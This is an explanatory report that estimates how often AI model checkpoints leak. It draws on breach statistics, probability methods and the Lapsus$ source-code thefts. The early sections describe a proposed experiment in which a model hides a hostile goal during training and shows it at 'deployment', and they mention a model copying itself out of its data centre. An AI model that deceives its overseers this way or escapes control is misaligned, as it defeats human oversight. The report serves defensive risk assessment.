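# Source-code leaks and data breaches as evidence on how often AI model checkpoints leak

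## What a leak rate for model checkpoints would have to measure

A large AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called *weights*, which largely determine how it behaves. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights. Developers save checkpoints throughout training so that they can restart after a hardware failure or compare one stage with another, and they keep more of them for the variants they train in research. A checkpoint is stored as one or more files, which people can steal, misplace or send to the wrong place as they can any other file.

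How often model checkpoints leak matters to anyone deciding whether to build a dangerous model, how long to keep it and how much to spend on guarding it. Very few leaks of weights are on record, so anyone estimating the rate has to look at better documented kinds of loss, such as corporate data breaches and stolen source code, and ask how far that evidence applies to weights. A *leak* here means any event in which a file reaches someone its holder did not intend to have it. *Theft* is a leak in which someone deliberately takes the file without permission.

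### What the holder of a checkpoint loses

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer whose weights leak can still run its model but no longer has exclusive possession of the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explains in its report on securing model weights why a thief would want this file above others. The weights condense the data, research and computing power that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the work and expense of training. He needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights.

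The developer also loses control over how the model is used. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, explains that anyone can download the weights of such a model, pass them on indefinitely, and bypass the safeguards or retrain the model at little cost. The report is about deliberate release, but the same applies to a leaked file once somebody posts it. If the thief keeps the file private, fewer people can misuse the model, but the developer still cannot get it back.

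### Models built to misbehave

When a commercial model leaks, much of the harm is lost money and competitive advantage. Researchers train a *deliberately misaligned model*, also called a model organism, to show a harmful trait so that they can study that trait. Such a model may have no commercial value, and its makers mainly need to keep it from leaking.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal by researchers at Anthropic, argued for building such models and outlined how. In one proposed experiment, researchers instruct a model at the start of every training conversation to tell users that it hates them, while the training rewards helpful, harmless and honest answers. They label these conversations as training and give the model a private scratchpad, whose contents they remove before scoring the answer. Afterwards they change the label to "deployment" and see whether the hostile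 goal returns.

The proposal includes arguments against itself, the first being that the work means "actively building models that are more dangerous than what would otherwise exist". Its reply is partly that the best models of 2023 still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive unaided, and that the researchers planned only to adjust existing models. The reply also depends on nobody releasing the model organisms publicly. Models have become far more capable since 2023, so the argument now depends more on this condition, but the proposal gives no probability that it will hold. A leak would break it even if nobody at the laboratory had decided to release the models.

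Critics compare building misaligned AI for research to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it and accept some risk that it escapes. Defenders answer that giving up the research would not remove the danger, because misaligned AI, unlike most engineered pathogens, may well arise even if nobody builds it on purpose. Both sides can agree that the makers should weigh an experiment's value against the probability of escape multiplied by the harm it would cause. The leak rate provides that probability but no information about the harm.

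### Counting leaks, and counting the chances for one

A *base rate* is how often an event happened in a set of past cases, per unit of exposure. The set of cases is the *reference class*. To state a base rate, one has to decide what counts as an event and as exposure.

The event here is a file getting out. An intruder who reaches a developer's network and leaves without the weights has not caused a leak in this sense. Neither has a competitor who questions a model many thousands of times and trains an imitation on the answers, although RAND includes that technique among its methods of attack. Files get out by four routes:

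- Intrusion: outsiders break into a network or a building and copy the file.
- Insider: an employee or contractor who has legitimate access takes it.
- Licensed recipient: someone who received the file under terms that forbid sharing passes it on.
- Mistake: the holder publishes the file by accident or leaves it where strangers can reach it.

A checkpoint would also leak if the model copied itself out of its data centre, and a rate based on thefts and mistakes by people cannot cover that.

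RAND classifies attacks much more finely, into 38 methods that range from exploiting unpatched software through bribery to armed break-in. After interviewing 32 experts, it scored each method for feasibility. The scores measure how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Turning them into leak rates would require knowing how many operations attackers attempt each year, and nobody outside the attackers' circles has that count.

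A workable unit of exposure is the *lab-year*, meaning one organisation holding unreleased weights for one year. Ten organisations over three years make thirty lab-years. Counting stops when an organisation publishes its weights because, as RAND points out, securing particular copies of a public model no longer has any value. The unit is crude, since a start-up with twenty staff and a single checkpoint adds as much exposure as a company with thousands of staff and hundreds of checkpoints. A rate per lab-year also measures how often organisations lose *some* model. Estimating the risk to one particular checkpoint therefore also requires an estimate of the chance that a given leak includes that file.

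### Leaks that nobody hears about

Public records contain only the leaks that became public. The relation is simple enough:

observed rate = true rate × probability of becoming public

If one leak in four becomes public, the true leak rate is four times the observed rate. Nobody can estimate the fraction of leaks that become public from the public record alone, because that record omits the leaks that stayed hidden. The estimate has to come from other sources, such as court files, confidential surveys or investigators' recollections.

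The limited evidence suggests that the factor can be small. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Theft of weights is especially hard to detect because, as SecurityWeek observes in an article on RAND's work, a capable intruder can copy the file without altering the original, so the owner may never find out.

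The factor also varies a great deal by route. When someone posts a checkpoint on a public forum, the leak becomes public almost at once, but the public may never hear of a checkpoint that a foreign intelligence service copies and keeps. The formula therefore works best when applied to each route separately, with the results then added together. A single average would hide the fact that the public record over-represents leaks that are easy to notice. Recent years need extra caution because leaks from those years have had less time to become public.

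As of 2024, RAND had counted only one definite leak of a model that was among the best when it leaked, and a second, debatable one. With so few cases, it is hard to estimate a leak rate without using other records, such as those of source-code leaks and data breaches.

### Which class does a checkpoint belong to?

Borrowing a rate from source-code leaks or data breaches raises an old problem in the philosophy of probability. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn pointed out that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, gave the problem its modern form in the twentieth century. To assign a probability to one event, we must first place it in a class, and different classes give different probabilities. For example, men of fifty, smokers and cyclists die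 at different rates, and it is unclear which rate gives the chance that a fifty-year-old man who smokes and cycles to work will die this year.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrowing a class tends to make its statistics less reliable. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and cycles has more in common with others who fit that description than with men in general, but there are fewer of them to count, and adding more details soon leaves only him in the class.

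Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects the other main interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines it as frequency. He separates a metaphysical question, whether an event has one true probability, from an epistemological one, which probability a person should act on. He answers the first by arguing that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so a person has one chance of dying given that they smoke and another given that they cycle, but no unconditional chance of dying. Someone who accepts this still has to choose which conditional probability to act on.

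A misaligned checkpoint on a laboratory's servers can be classed as a confidential file at a technology company, valuable intellectual property, a research artefact that perhaps a dozen people use, or a set of model weights. Confidential files in general leak often and there is plenty of data on them, but there is hardly any on model weights, which are the closest match.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making predictions about very many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. An insurer with a hundred thousand policies can check which groupings predicted its claims. Only one or two leaks of leading models are known, which is too few for a comparable check.

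### The case for borrowing a rate anyway

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave the standard reason for using past cases even when the fit is imperfect. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), they argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the plan and the details at hand. Taking the *outside view* means setting those details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out.

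The article's best-known example, reproduced in *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, concerns a team writing a school curriculum in Israel in 1976. Its members privately estimated that they would need another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 per cent had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average. His own earlier estimate had not taken any of this into account. The team finished about eight years later.

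A security team at an AI developer is in much the same position. It knows its own security measures and has a plan for each threat it has thought of, but most of the organisations that suffered breaches had plans too.

Risk estimates may also be biased on purpose, which is another reason to use data from other organisations. Flyvbjerg (2003), a researcher on large construction projects, complained that Lovallo and Kahneman underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. Researchers who want to run an experiment have a similar motive to understate the risk of escape, and the people who choose such work may be those least worried about that risk. A rate based on other organisations' losses is harder to distort, though the choice of which organisations to include could still skew it.

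Kahneman made fairly modest claims for the method. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he called the accuracy of the curriculum forecast a fluke and treated the base rate as an anchor to adjust after learning more about the case. He wrote that the method gives a ballpark estimate *if* the reference class is properly chosen.

Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* argues that people had come to use "outside view" for all sorts of reasoning, including plain intuition, and that this reasoning borrowed a prestige only real reference classes had earned. A real reference class needs a large sample of cases that closely resemble the one being predicted, and anything looser is an analogy. The construction industry has such a class. Jason Collins's *The outside view* describes how planners of London's Crossrail could draw on Flyvbjerg's database of past major projects, but no comparable database exists for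 leaked models.

An estimate from a loosely matched reference class can be worse than no estimate. Suppose an insurer wants to know how often thieves take fire engines, and borrows the rate for cars. Cars are left on the street overnight and are easy to resell, while fire engines are kept in staffed buildings and are hard to hide. The borrowed rate could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and the insurer might still mistake it for data. Without a figure, the insurer would at least go and look at the fire station. One participant in the forum discussion *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* recommends roughly the same approach, in which people who cannot agree on the class stop trading comparisons and examine the causes at work in the thing itself.

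The two positions are closer than they sound. In a 2023 interview, Kahneman advised picking more than one class and comparing them, advice that he credited to Flyvbjerg and that Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023) reproduces. If the classes agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, more thinking is needed about causes. For checkpoints, this means comparing several rates and asking what makes a checkpoint easier or harder to lose than the files each rate covers.

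### The arithmetic of rare events

Two pieces of statistics make such rates usable. The first is the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many events to expect when they happen independently and at a steady average rate. Suppose a town has 40 lifts and engineers log ten breakdowns in five years. That is ten events in 200 lift-years, or 0.05 per lift-year. For a building with four lifts over the same five years, multiply the rate by the exposure: 0.05 × 20 gives an expected number, *m*, of 1. The probability of seeing exactly *k* breakdowns is then

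P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k* (with 0! equal to 1). The chance of no breakdown is 37 per cent, of exactly one also 37 per cent, and of two or more 26 per cent. More than a third of such buildings would have a spotless record through luck alone. The chance of at least one event is always 1 − e^(−*m*), which converts a yearly rate into a probability over any period.

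The same distribution shows how imprecisely a small count estimates a rate. Ten breakdowns in 200 lift-years give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.092 breakdowns per lift-year. Three breakdowns would give an interval of about 0.003 to 0.044, whose upper end is fourteen times the lower. Both intervals assume that breakdowns are independent. If one faulty batch of cables stopped six lifts in a week, the ten breakdowns would provide less information about the rate, and the interval should be wider.

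The second tool is for records that contain no events. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. It recommends the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper 95 per cent limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, for *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without severing a bile duct can rule out a risk much above 3 per cent, but cannot rule out smaller risks. The limit is the risk *p* that would still produce a record with no events one time in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same reasoning applies to rates, with exposure in place of *n*.

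Under-reporting raises the upper limit, because zero reported events limit only the rate of reported events. The limit on the true rate is that figure divided by the probability that an event becomes public. If a hospital has no reported drug errors in 300 ward-months, the rule of three suggests at most 0.01 reported errors per ward-month. If staff report only one error in ten, the limit for all errors is 0.1 per ward-month.

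The rule of three gives a ceiling, which people often use as if it were an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such ceilings in one calculation compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* says it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommends starting from a prior belief about the rate and updating it on the clean record. Suppose experience with lifts elsewhere counts as two breakdowns in 40 lift-years, and a new building then runs for 20 lift-years without any. The simplest version of the method adds the two records, which gives two breakdowns in 60 lift-years, or 0.033 per lift-year. The rule of three, applied to the new building alone, gives a ceiling of 0.15. The lower figure is the better estimate only if the lifts elsewhere resemble these ones, and the weight of 40 lift-years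 is itself a judgement about how close the resemblance is.

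## Breach statistics: the Cyentia and Verizon datasets

Companies disclose thousands of security incidents a year, so corporate breaches offer a far larger reference class than leaks of model weights do. Two recurring reports supply much of what the public knows about these breaches. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the research firm Cyentia Institute, estimates how likely a company is to have a security incident in a given year. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes how breaches happened and what the intruders took. Neither report gives the chance that someone steals a particular file, but together they cover several of the steps that lead to such a theft.

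### A yearly probability for a typical firm

The Cyentia study uses a commercial database of more than 150,000 security incidents, which the data company Zywave compiles from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. An incident is anything that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a firm's information, including theft, website defacement and system failures not caused by an attack.

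The researchers count each organisation's incidents in rolling twelve-month windows from 2008 to 2024. They then fit a statistical model in which the underlying frequency can vary with industry, revenue and time. A typical firm's estimated probability of having at least one incident in a year rose from 2.5 per cent in 2008 to 9.3 per cent in 2024. The latest figure was 8.4 per cent for the information sector, which includes software publishers, telecoms companies and broadcasters, compared with 11.2 per cent for manufacturing and 6.8 per cent for finance.

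Calculating a probability per firm requires a count of firms, and nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide. The researchers therefore counted only firms in the incident database, all of which have had at least one recorded incident. In their method appendix, they call the result an upper bound and concede that it leaves out "some extremely secure or lucky firms". They argue that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one already, and that a cautious figure suits risk managers.

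The choice of denominator can change the estimate a great deal. In a hypothetical region with 1,000 firms, 200 have ever reported an incident and 18 report one this year. The yearly probability is 9 per cent if we divide by the 200 and 1.8 per cent if we divide by all 1,000. A leak rate per lab-year has to include laboratories with clean records, so in this respect the Cyentia figures are too high to use without adjustment.

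Size makes more difference than industry. An appendix to the study compares firms in each revenue band with the median organisation:

| Annual revenue | Probability relative to the median | Yearly probability if the median is 9.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.60 | 6% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 | 6% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 7% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 | 11% |
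| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | 23% |
| Over $100 billion | 3.46 | 32% |

The last column is only a rough conversion, because the appendix does not give the median organisation's probability. AI developers range from start-ups to some of the largest companies in the world, so the breach rates borrowed for them could differ almost sixfold based on revenue alone.

The study also compares the number of incidents in each size band with the number of firms in it, using business-register data from Dun & Bradstreet. On that measure, the gap between the largest and smallest firms is more than a thousandfold. The result differs from the first comparison partly because a giant company can have many incidents in a year, which a probability of *at least one* cannot reflect. It also differs because the first comparison leaves out firms that have never had a recorded incident, which includes most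 small firms.

Some of the study's figures also disagree with each other. The list of key findings says the yearly probability for firms above $100 billion fell by 50 per cent, while the main text says it fell by a third. Risk more than doubled for firms below $1 billion in one of these passages, and for firms below $100 million in the other. The information sector's rate is harder to pin down. The appendix puts it at 1.55 times the median, which would be about 14 per cent a year, but the chart of recent probabilities puts it at 8.4 per cent, below the typical firm's. The appendix updates tables from earlier editions, which pooled ten years of data, so it may reflect a period when the sector fared worse. The study does not explain the gap, so a range of 8 to 14 per cent represents its findings more fairly than 8.4 per cent alone.

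The Cyentia Institute attributes part of the early rise in recorded incidents after 2008 to new disclosure laws, so the rise does not measure attacks alone. It links a plateau that began in 2013 to intruders who worked slowly and quietly instead of grabbing data and leaving. If that explanation is right, recorded incidents levelled off partly because attackers became better at hiding, which is a weakness in a record used to study espionage.

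### Shares without a rate

Verizon compiles anonymised case records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurers. Its analysts translate the records into a common vocabulary called VERIS, which covers who acted, what they did, what they affected and what harm followed. The 2026 edition of its report covers 31,861 incidents, which Verizon dates from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. In 22,625 of them, someone confirmed that data had been disclosed to an unauthorised party. Verizon calls these *breaches*, and they are much closer to leaks than incidents in general are.

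Verizon has no count of the companies that had no breach, so it can give the share of breaches that happened in a certain way, but not a yearly rate. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the report, warns readers not to confuse the two. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, appeared in 48 per cent of the breaches, but this does not mean that a company has a 48 per cent chance of an attack. A case enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, and a sufficiently detailed record reached one of the contributors.

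Verizon sorts breaches into patterns. The largest is *system intrusion* (61 per cent), in which attackers typically combine hacking and malicious software over several steps. Staff errors account for 8 per cent and *privilege misuse*, in which insiders abuse their access, for 3 per cent. Most of the rest are attacks that trick employees or exploit simple weaknesses in web applications.

These patterns correspond fairly well to three of the routes by which a checkpoint could leak: intrusion, mistake and insider. None corresponds to a leak by a licensed recipient, such as a university team that passes a checkpoint to a friend. Third parties were involved in 48 per cent of breaches, but Verizon's definition covers flaws in a supplier's software, suppliers that store a client's data, and suppliers whose connection to the client's network lets an attacker in. An AI developer that rents cloud servers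 runs all of these risks, but they are different from the risk that a licensee shares the checkpoint. Breaches involving third parties are also counted under the patterns, so adding the 48 per cent to the pattern figures would count them twice.

The shares change a lot between editions. In the 2024 edition, system intrusion had 36 per cent, errors 25 per cent and misuse 8 per cent. Verizon attributes part of the drop in misuse to changes in who contributes data, and for the latest edition it expanded its bulk collection of cases from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Adding thousands of ransomware cases lowers the *share* of errors even if the number of errors stays the same, so the roughly threefold fall in that share over two years is weak evidence that office staff became more careful.

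### What the intruders took

The information sector had 1,703 incidents in Verizon's data, including 1,099 breaches. Outsiders were involved in 89 per cent of the breaches. Where Verizon knew the motive, it was money in 84 per cent and espionage in 16 per cent. The intruders took internal data such as emails, plans and reports in 52 per cent of cases, personal data in 39 per cent, miscellaneous data in 31 per cent and login credentials in 24 per cent.

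Some AI developers might belong in the professional and scientific services sector instead. That sector had 2,558 breaches, more than twice as many, but espionage was the motive in only 5 per cent of them.

VERIS has separate codes for source code and for trade secrets, which it labels "Secrets". Neither is among the four most common types of data in either sector, so each type's share is at most that of the fourth most common type, which is 24 per cent in the information sector and 11 per cent in professional services.

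Verizon's figures by pattern allow a closer estimate. Attackers took trade secrets in 13 per cent of system intrusions, 15 per cent of web application attacks and 27 per cent of privilege misuse cases. Multiplying those percentages by the number of breaches in each pattern gives about 2,300 breaches involving trade secrets, or roughly a tenth of all breaches. The calculation leaves out the other patterns and assumes that cases with unknown data types resemble the rest. *Verizon DBIR* (2024), from the trade magazine *Security Management*, gives a similar figure for an earlier year, when secrets featured in under 10 per cent of breaches.

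On these numbers, an insider who abuses access is twice as likely as an intruder to take secrets, but intrusions account for nearly nine times as many such cases because they are far more common. Studies of insiders are a better guide to insider theft, since employers can often deal with a thieving employee privately and breach datasets may miss those cases.

Source code comes up in a few places in Verizon's report. Its chronology of the year includes a breach of F5, a network equipment company, in which state-backed hackers gained long-term access to the development environment. They took source code for F5's BIG-IP product and details of flaws the company had not yet made public. This closely resembles checkpoint theft, because the attackers reached the place where a company builds its main product and copied something they could study at leisure. However, a single case is not enough to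 estimate how often such thefts happen.

Among 858,440 alerts about employees sending company data to outside AI services, which Verizon keeps separate from its breach count, source code was the most common type of data by a wide margin. Another 3.2 per cent of policy violations involved research and technical documents. The alerts show that employees send valuable text outside the company for convenience, often without thinking of it as a leak, and that a breach count leaves out nearly all of it. But pasting a few hundred lines into a chatbot is much easier than sending it a checkpoint, so the frequency of these alerts is weak evidence of how often weights leak.

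### From a breached company to one stolen file

Security specialists call a company's most valuable assets its *crown jewels*. A breach statistic counts a company as breached whether the intruder took the crown jewels or the canteen rota. To get from one to the other, the probability has to pass through several steps:

P(file taken) = P(incident) × P(disclosure, given an incident) × P(secrets taken, given disclosure) × P(this file, given that secrets were taken)

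The two datasets give rough values for the first three terms. Cyentia's probability for the information sector is 0.084. In Verizon's data for the same sector, 1,099 of 1,703 incidents, or 0.65, involved confirmed disclosure. The share with trade secrets, across all sectors, is about 0.10. The product is 0.0055, or roughly one theft of trade secrets per 180 firm-years. Replacing the 0.10 with the information sector's ceiling of 24 per cent for secrets would raise the result to 1.3 per cent a year.

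This estimate multiplies figures from two datasets that different people collected under different rules, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Many of Cyentia's incidents would never have reached Verizon's contributors, and the proportion of incidents that involved disclosure may differ between the datasets.

Neither dataset gives any evidence on the last term, the share of trade-secret thefts that include the checkpoint. A software company's trade secrets may also include designs, pricing, customer contracts and unreleased products, and the theft of any of these is counted. If every such theft included the checkpoint, the yearly probability would stay at about 0.5 per cent, but if only one in ten did, it would fall to about 0.05 per cent.

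Verizon has some evidence on how far an intruder can get. Assessors mapped the accounts and permissions inside company networks and traced the paths from an ordinary account to the most powerful ones. In 16 per cent of organisations, an intruder with low-level access had about an 80 per cent or better chance of taking over a key administrative account or system. Administrators can often read almost everything, so most successful intrusions at such a company could give the intruder access to its most valuable files. The intruder would still have to find the right file, decide to take it and copy it out unnoticed.

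### The open database

A better value for the third term might come from Verizon's *The VERIS Community Database*, an open collection of publicly reported incidents. Verizon has encouraged this kind of use, and its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) has an appendix on estimating risk with the database. Because VERIS has a separate category for source code, a researcher could use that instead of the broad category of trade secrets, as a closer match to weights.

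The database's front page breaks incidents down by year and by the combination of action and system affected, but it doesn't give the share of breaches that involved source code. Calculating that share requires going through the individual records and dividing the number of those breaches by the number of all breaches in which the type of data is known.

The answer would need correcting for how the maintainers choose incidents. They pick most at random, with a preference for recent ones, but deliberately add healthcare cases and some they consider a priority. Their tally from January 2018 lists 10,778 candidate incidents, including 1,206 healthcare selections and 322 priority cases. In 2016 these selections made up about 30 per cent of the total.

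Hospitals hold many patient records and little valuable source code, so the healthcare selections would lower the share of breaches that involve source code. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 breaches involved source code, and that 300 of the 1,000 were healthcare selections with none. Without those 300, the share would be 1.4 per cent instead of 1.0. Priority cases could raise the share if the maintainers favour famous thefts. The records carry a label for each kind of selection, so anyone can remove these cases and recount. Thefts that never became public are a greater difficulty, because no label identifies them.

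### Thefts that nobody has to report

Breach notification laws mostly protect people whose personal details have leaked. A hospital that loses patient records has to tell the patients, but a company that loses a design file has no such group to notify. Verizon's analysts acknowledged in 2024 that this affects their own figures. Personal data was the most common type of data breached that year, involved in nearly 60 per cent of breaches. In a passage reproduced by Security Management, the analysts called its top position "in a way a self-fulfilling curse", because the breaches that companies must disclose are the ones that involve customers.

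Two years later, personal data had fallen to 23 per cent and internal data led with 67 per cent. Thieves may have somewhat changed what they steal, but Verizon had also gathered many more cases from extortion campaigns, where the victim's legal duties matter less. A change that large suggests the mix of stolen data in such a report depends heavily on how its compilers hear about breaches.

The size of the distortion follows from simple arithmetic. If thefts of trade secrets become public less often than other breaches, then

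true odds = observed odds × (publicity rate of other breaches ÷ publicity rate of secrets thefts)

If secrets thefts make up 10 per cent of recorded breaches, their observed odds are 1 to 9. Suppose that only a tenth of secrets thefts become known, compared with half of other breaches. The true odds would then be 5 to 9, so secrets thefts would make up 36 per cent of all breaches, and the number per firm-year would be ten times the number on record. Both publicity rates are hypothetical, and the data cannot be used to estimate them.

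Verizon's data is less exposed to this problem than a purely public record, because investigators and insurers see cases that never reach the news. Cyentia's researchers, who rely on public records, say they have "high confidence that significant cyber events are well represented". That is plausible for an attack that shuts down a factory, since customers and shareholders notice, but less plausible for a theft in which someone copies a file without disrupting anything.

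As a partial check, the researchers compared Zywave's records for 2024 with incidents collected by Feedly, which monitors online news and threat reports. Among the ways attackers got in, compromise of a software supplier ranked third in Feedly's data and ninth in Zywave's. The researchers suspect that journalists dig for such details and that companies leave them out of formal disclosures. The median loss was also much higher in Feedly's data, at $28.5 million compared with $950,000 in Zywave's. The theft of a checkpoint from a well-known laboratory would probably attract similar news coverage, but only after somebody had discovered the theft and talked about it.

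Correcting for under-reporting would therefore raise the borrowed rate, while correcting for Cyentia's exclusion of firms with no recorded breaches would lower it. Either correction could be a factor of five or ten, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

### Does ransomware spoil the comparison?

Ransomware appeared in 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's dataset and in 77 per cent of those classed as system intrusions. A gang that wants a quick payment has little use for a language model, so one might object that about half the breaches are irrelevant to checkpoint leaks and that the rate borrowed from the breach data should be halved.

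The breakdown of stolen data, however, suggests that recorded thefts of trade secrets come largely from spies and rarely from ransomware gangs. In the 7,152 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, the recorded motive was always money, and trade secrets are not among the four most common types of data stolen, the fourth of which has a share of only 1 per cent. In utilities, espionage was a motive in 71 per cent of breaches, and intruders took secrets in 68 per cent. In agriculture, the figures were 29 and 36 per cent.

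The estimate that one breach in ten involves secrets already includes the ransomware cases. Removing them would roughly halve the probability of a breach and roughly double the share of breaches that involve secrets, so the product of the two would stay about the same. The objection does show that the total number of breaches is a poor guide to changes in the risk to a checkpoint. If ransomware doubled next year and espionage stayed level, Cyentia's yearly probability of a breach would rise, but the threat to the weights might hardly change.

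Ransomware could be more relevant than the figures suggest, for two reasons. Gangs often copy files before locking them so that they can threaten to publish them, and a laboratory's most valuable model would be a good target for such extortion. Analysts who code such a case may also record a large bundle of stolen files as "internal" without knowing whether it contained trade secrets. On the other hand, Verizon warns that ransomware may be over-represented because gangs advertise their victims, which makes cases easy to find. Verizon also suspects that gangs invent some of these victims.

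### How quickly the figures go out of date

The Cyentia record ends in 2024 and Verizon's in October 2025. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered its data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that shook the security industry.

Defenders were already losing ground. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 per cent of the breaches Verizon examined for initial access, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the American government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38 per cent, and the median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. AI that finds flaws faster than companies can fix them would make this worse, although defenders can use the same tools on their own code.

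Verizon also worked with Anthropic to examine 793 users Anthropic had sanctioned for malicious activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Most had sought help with well-known techniques, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the techniques observed were rare. Verizon's analysts concluded that AI was mainly speeding up familiar attacks, but added that this assessment might be obsolete by publication.

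Past changes in the overall rate were slower. Cyentia's probability for a typical firm rose by roughly half, from about 6 per cent in the mid-2010s to 9.3 per cent in 2024. The rate may well rise faster in the coming years. But even a doubling since 2024 would change the estimate less than lowering the assumed share of thefts that become public from one in two to one in ten.

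## The Lapsus$ thefts of source code from Nvidia, Samsung and others

Source code is more like model weights than most of the data in breach statistics. It is expensive to produce, almost free to copy, and among the most valuable things many technology companies own. In 2021 and 2022, a group called Lapsus$ stole source code from several of the richest of these companies and posted much of it online.

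The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board was a panel of US officials and private-sector specialists who reviewed major cyber incidents for the government. For this review, it heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals and read about 130 published sources. It could not compel anyone to take part, and some known victims declined. The report does not name most victims, but its footnotes cite news stories that identify many of them.

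### A small group using ordinary methods

As of April 2022, investigators knew of eight to ten members of Lapsus$, mainly in Britain and Brazil. Several of the people behind the attacks were minors. The Cyber Safety Review Board received no evidence that a state supported the group. Lapsus$ ran a public Telegram channel, where it announced attacks to tens of thousands of followers, advertised for insiders and held polls on whom to attack next.

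Lapsus$ members also worked with other gangs, and researchers often disagreed about who had done what. The Board therefore studied a wider set of attackers who used similar methods, without trying to determine which attacks Lapsus$ had carried out. The thefts described here as the work of Lapsus$ may have been carried out by several different attackers.

The attackers mostly got in by deceiving people and using stolen logins. They bought passwords from criminals, posed as employees or help-desk staff, and took over employees' phone numbers to intercept login codes. Sometimes they sent an employee repeated login requests until the employee approved one. They also paid insiders, and Lapsus$ offered telecoms staff as much as $20,000 a week for help. Researchers saw them exploit known software flaws but no previously unknown ones.

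Once inside a company's systems, Lapsus$ searched shared documents, chat messages and code repositories for more passwords. At one company, the group found internal guides to reaching the source code. It also got in through contractors. In January 2022, attackers compromised the computer of a support contractor for Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. They were trying to reach Okta's internal tools and, through them, its customers.

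### Nvidia, February 2022

Nvidia designs graphics cards and the chips that train many AI models. In a statement printed in IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*, the company said it became aware of an intrusion on 23 February 2022. The trade site MSSP Alert's timeline gives 23 January, which is probably a mistake, since Nvidia itself gave a specific date. Nvidia's statement does not include the date the intruders first got in, so outsiders cannot tell how long they had been copying files.

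On 24 February, Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the attack on Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms company data was stolen in cyberattack last week* (2022). The group said it had taken one terabyte (1,000 GB) of data, and it demanded payment for not releasing it. Screenshots of what appeared to be employee passwords followed two days later. By 1 March the group had released a first batch of files. TechRadar's *Nvidia hack saw employee details leaked online* reported that the batch was 19 GB and included the source code for DLSS, Nvidia's software for raising the frame rate of games.

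At one point the group demanded that Nvidia remove a limit that made some of its graphics cards less useful for mining cryptocurrency. It then threatened to publish Nvidia's files on current and future cards unless the company made its graphics drivers open source "from now on and forever". It also offered to sell a way round the mining limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the extortion failed and that nobody knows whether anyone bought the workaround. The group probably wanted more than money, because open-source drivers would have pleased gamers and programmers but earned it nothing.

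On 1 March, Nvidia confirmed that the attacker had taken employee credentials and "some Nvidia proprietary information" and had begun leaking it. Nvidia did not say how much data was taken or mention DLSS. TechRadar's article nevertheless opens by saying that Nvidia had confirmed the loss of a terabyte, and Lyon (2026), in *GTA 6 leaker pleads guilty to Nvidia, Uber, Microsoft hacks*, still states the terabyte figure as fact. The Board writes more cautiously that the attackers *claimed* to have stolen 1 TB and released about 150 GB.

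At least some of the stolen data was genuine. It included two of the digital certificates Nvidia uses to sign its software, and criminals later used them to make malicious programs look legitimate. The total size of the theft is uncertain by a factor of nearly seven. Lapsus$ had threatened to publish everything and had little reason to hold files back once the extortion had failed, so the missing 850 GB is some evidence that it exaggerated. But British police arrested seven people in connection with the group on 24 March, which may have interrupted its plans. 150 GB is the safer figure for judging how much data can leave a well-funded company before anyone stops it.

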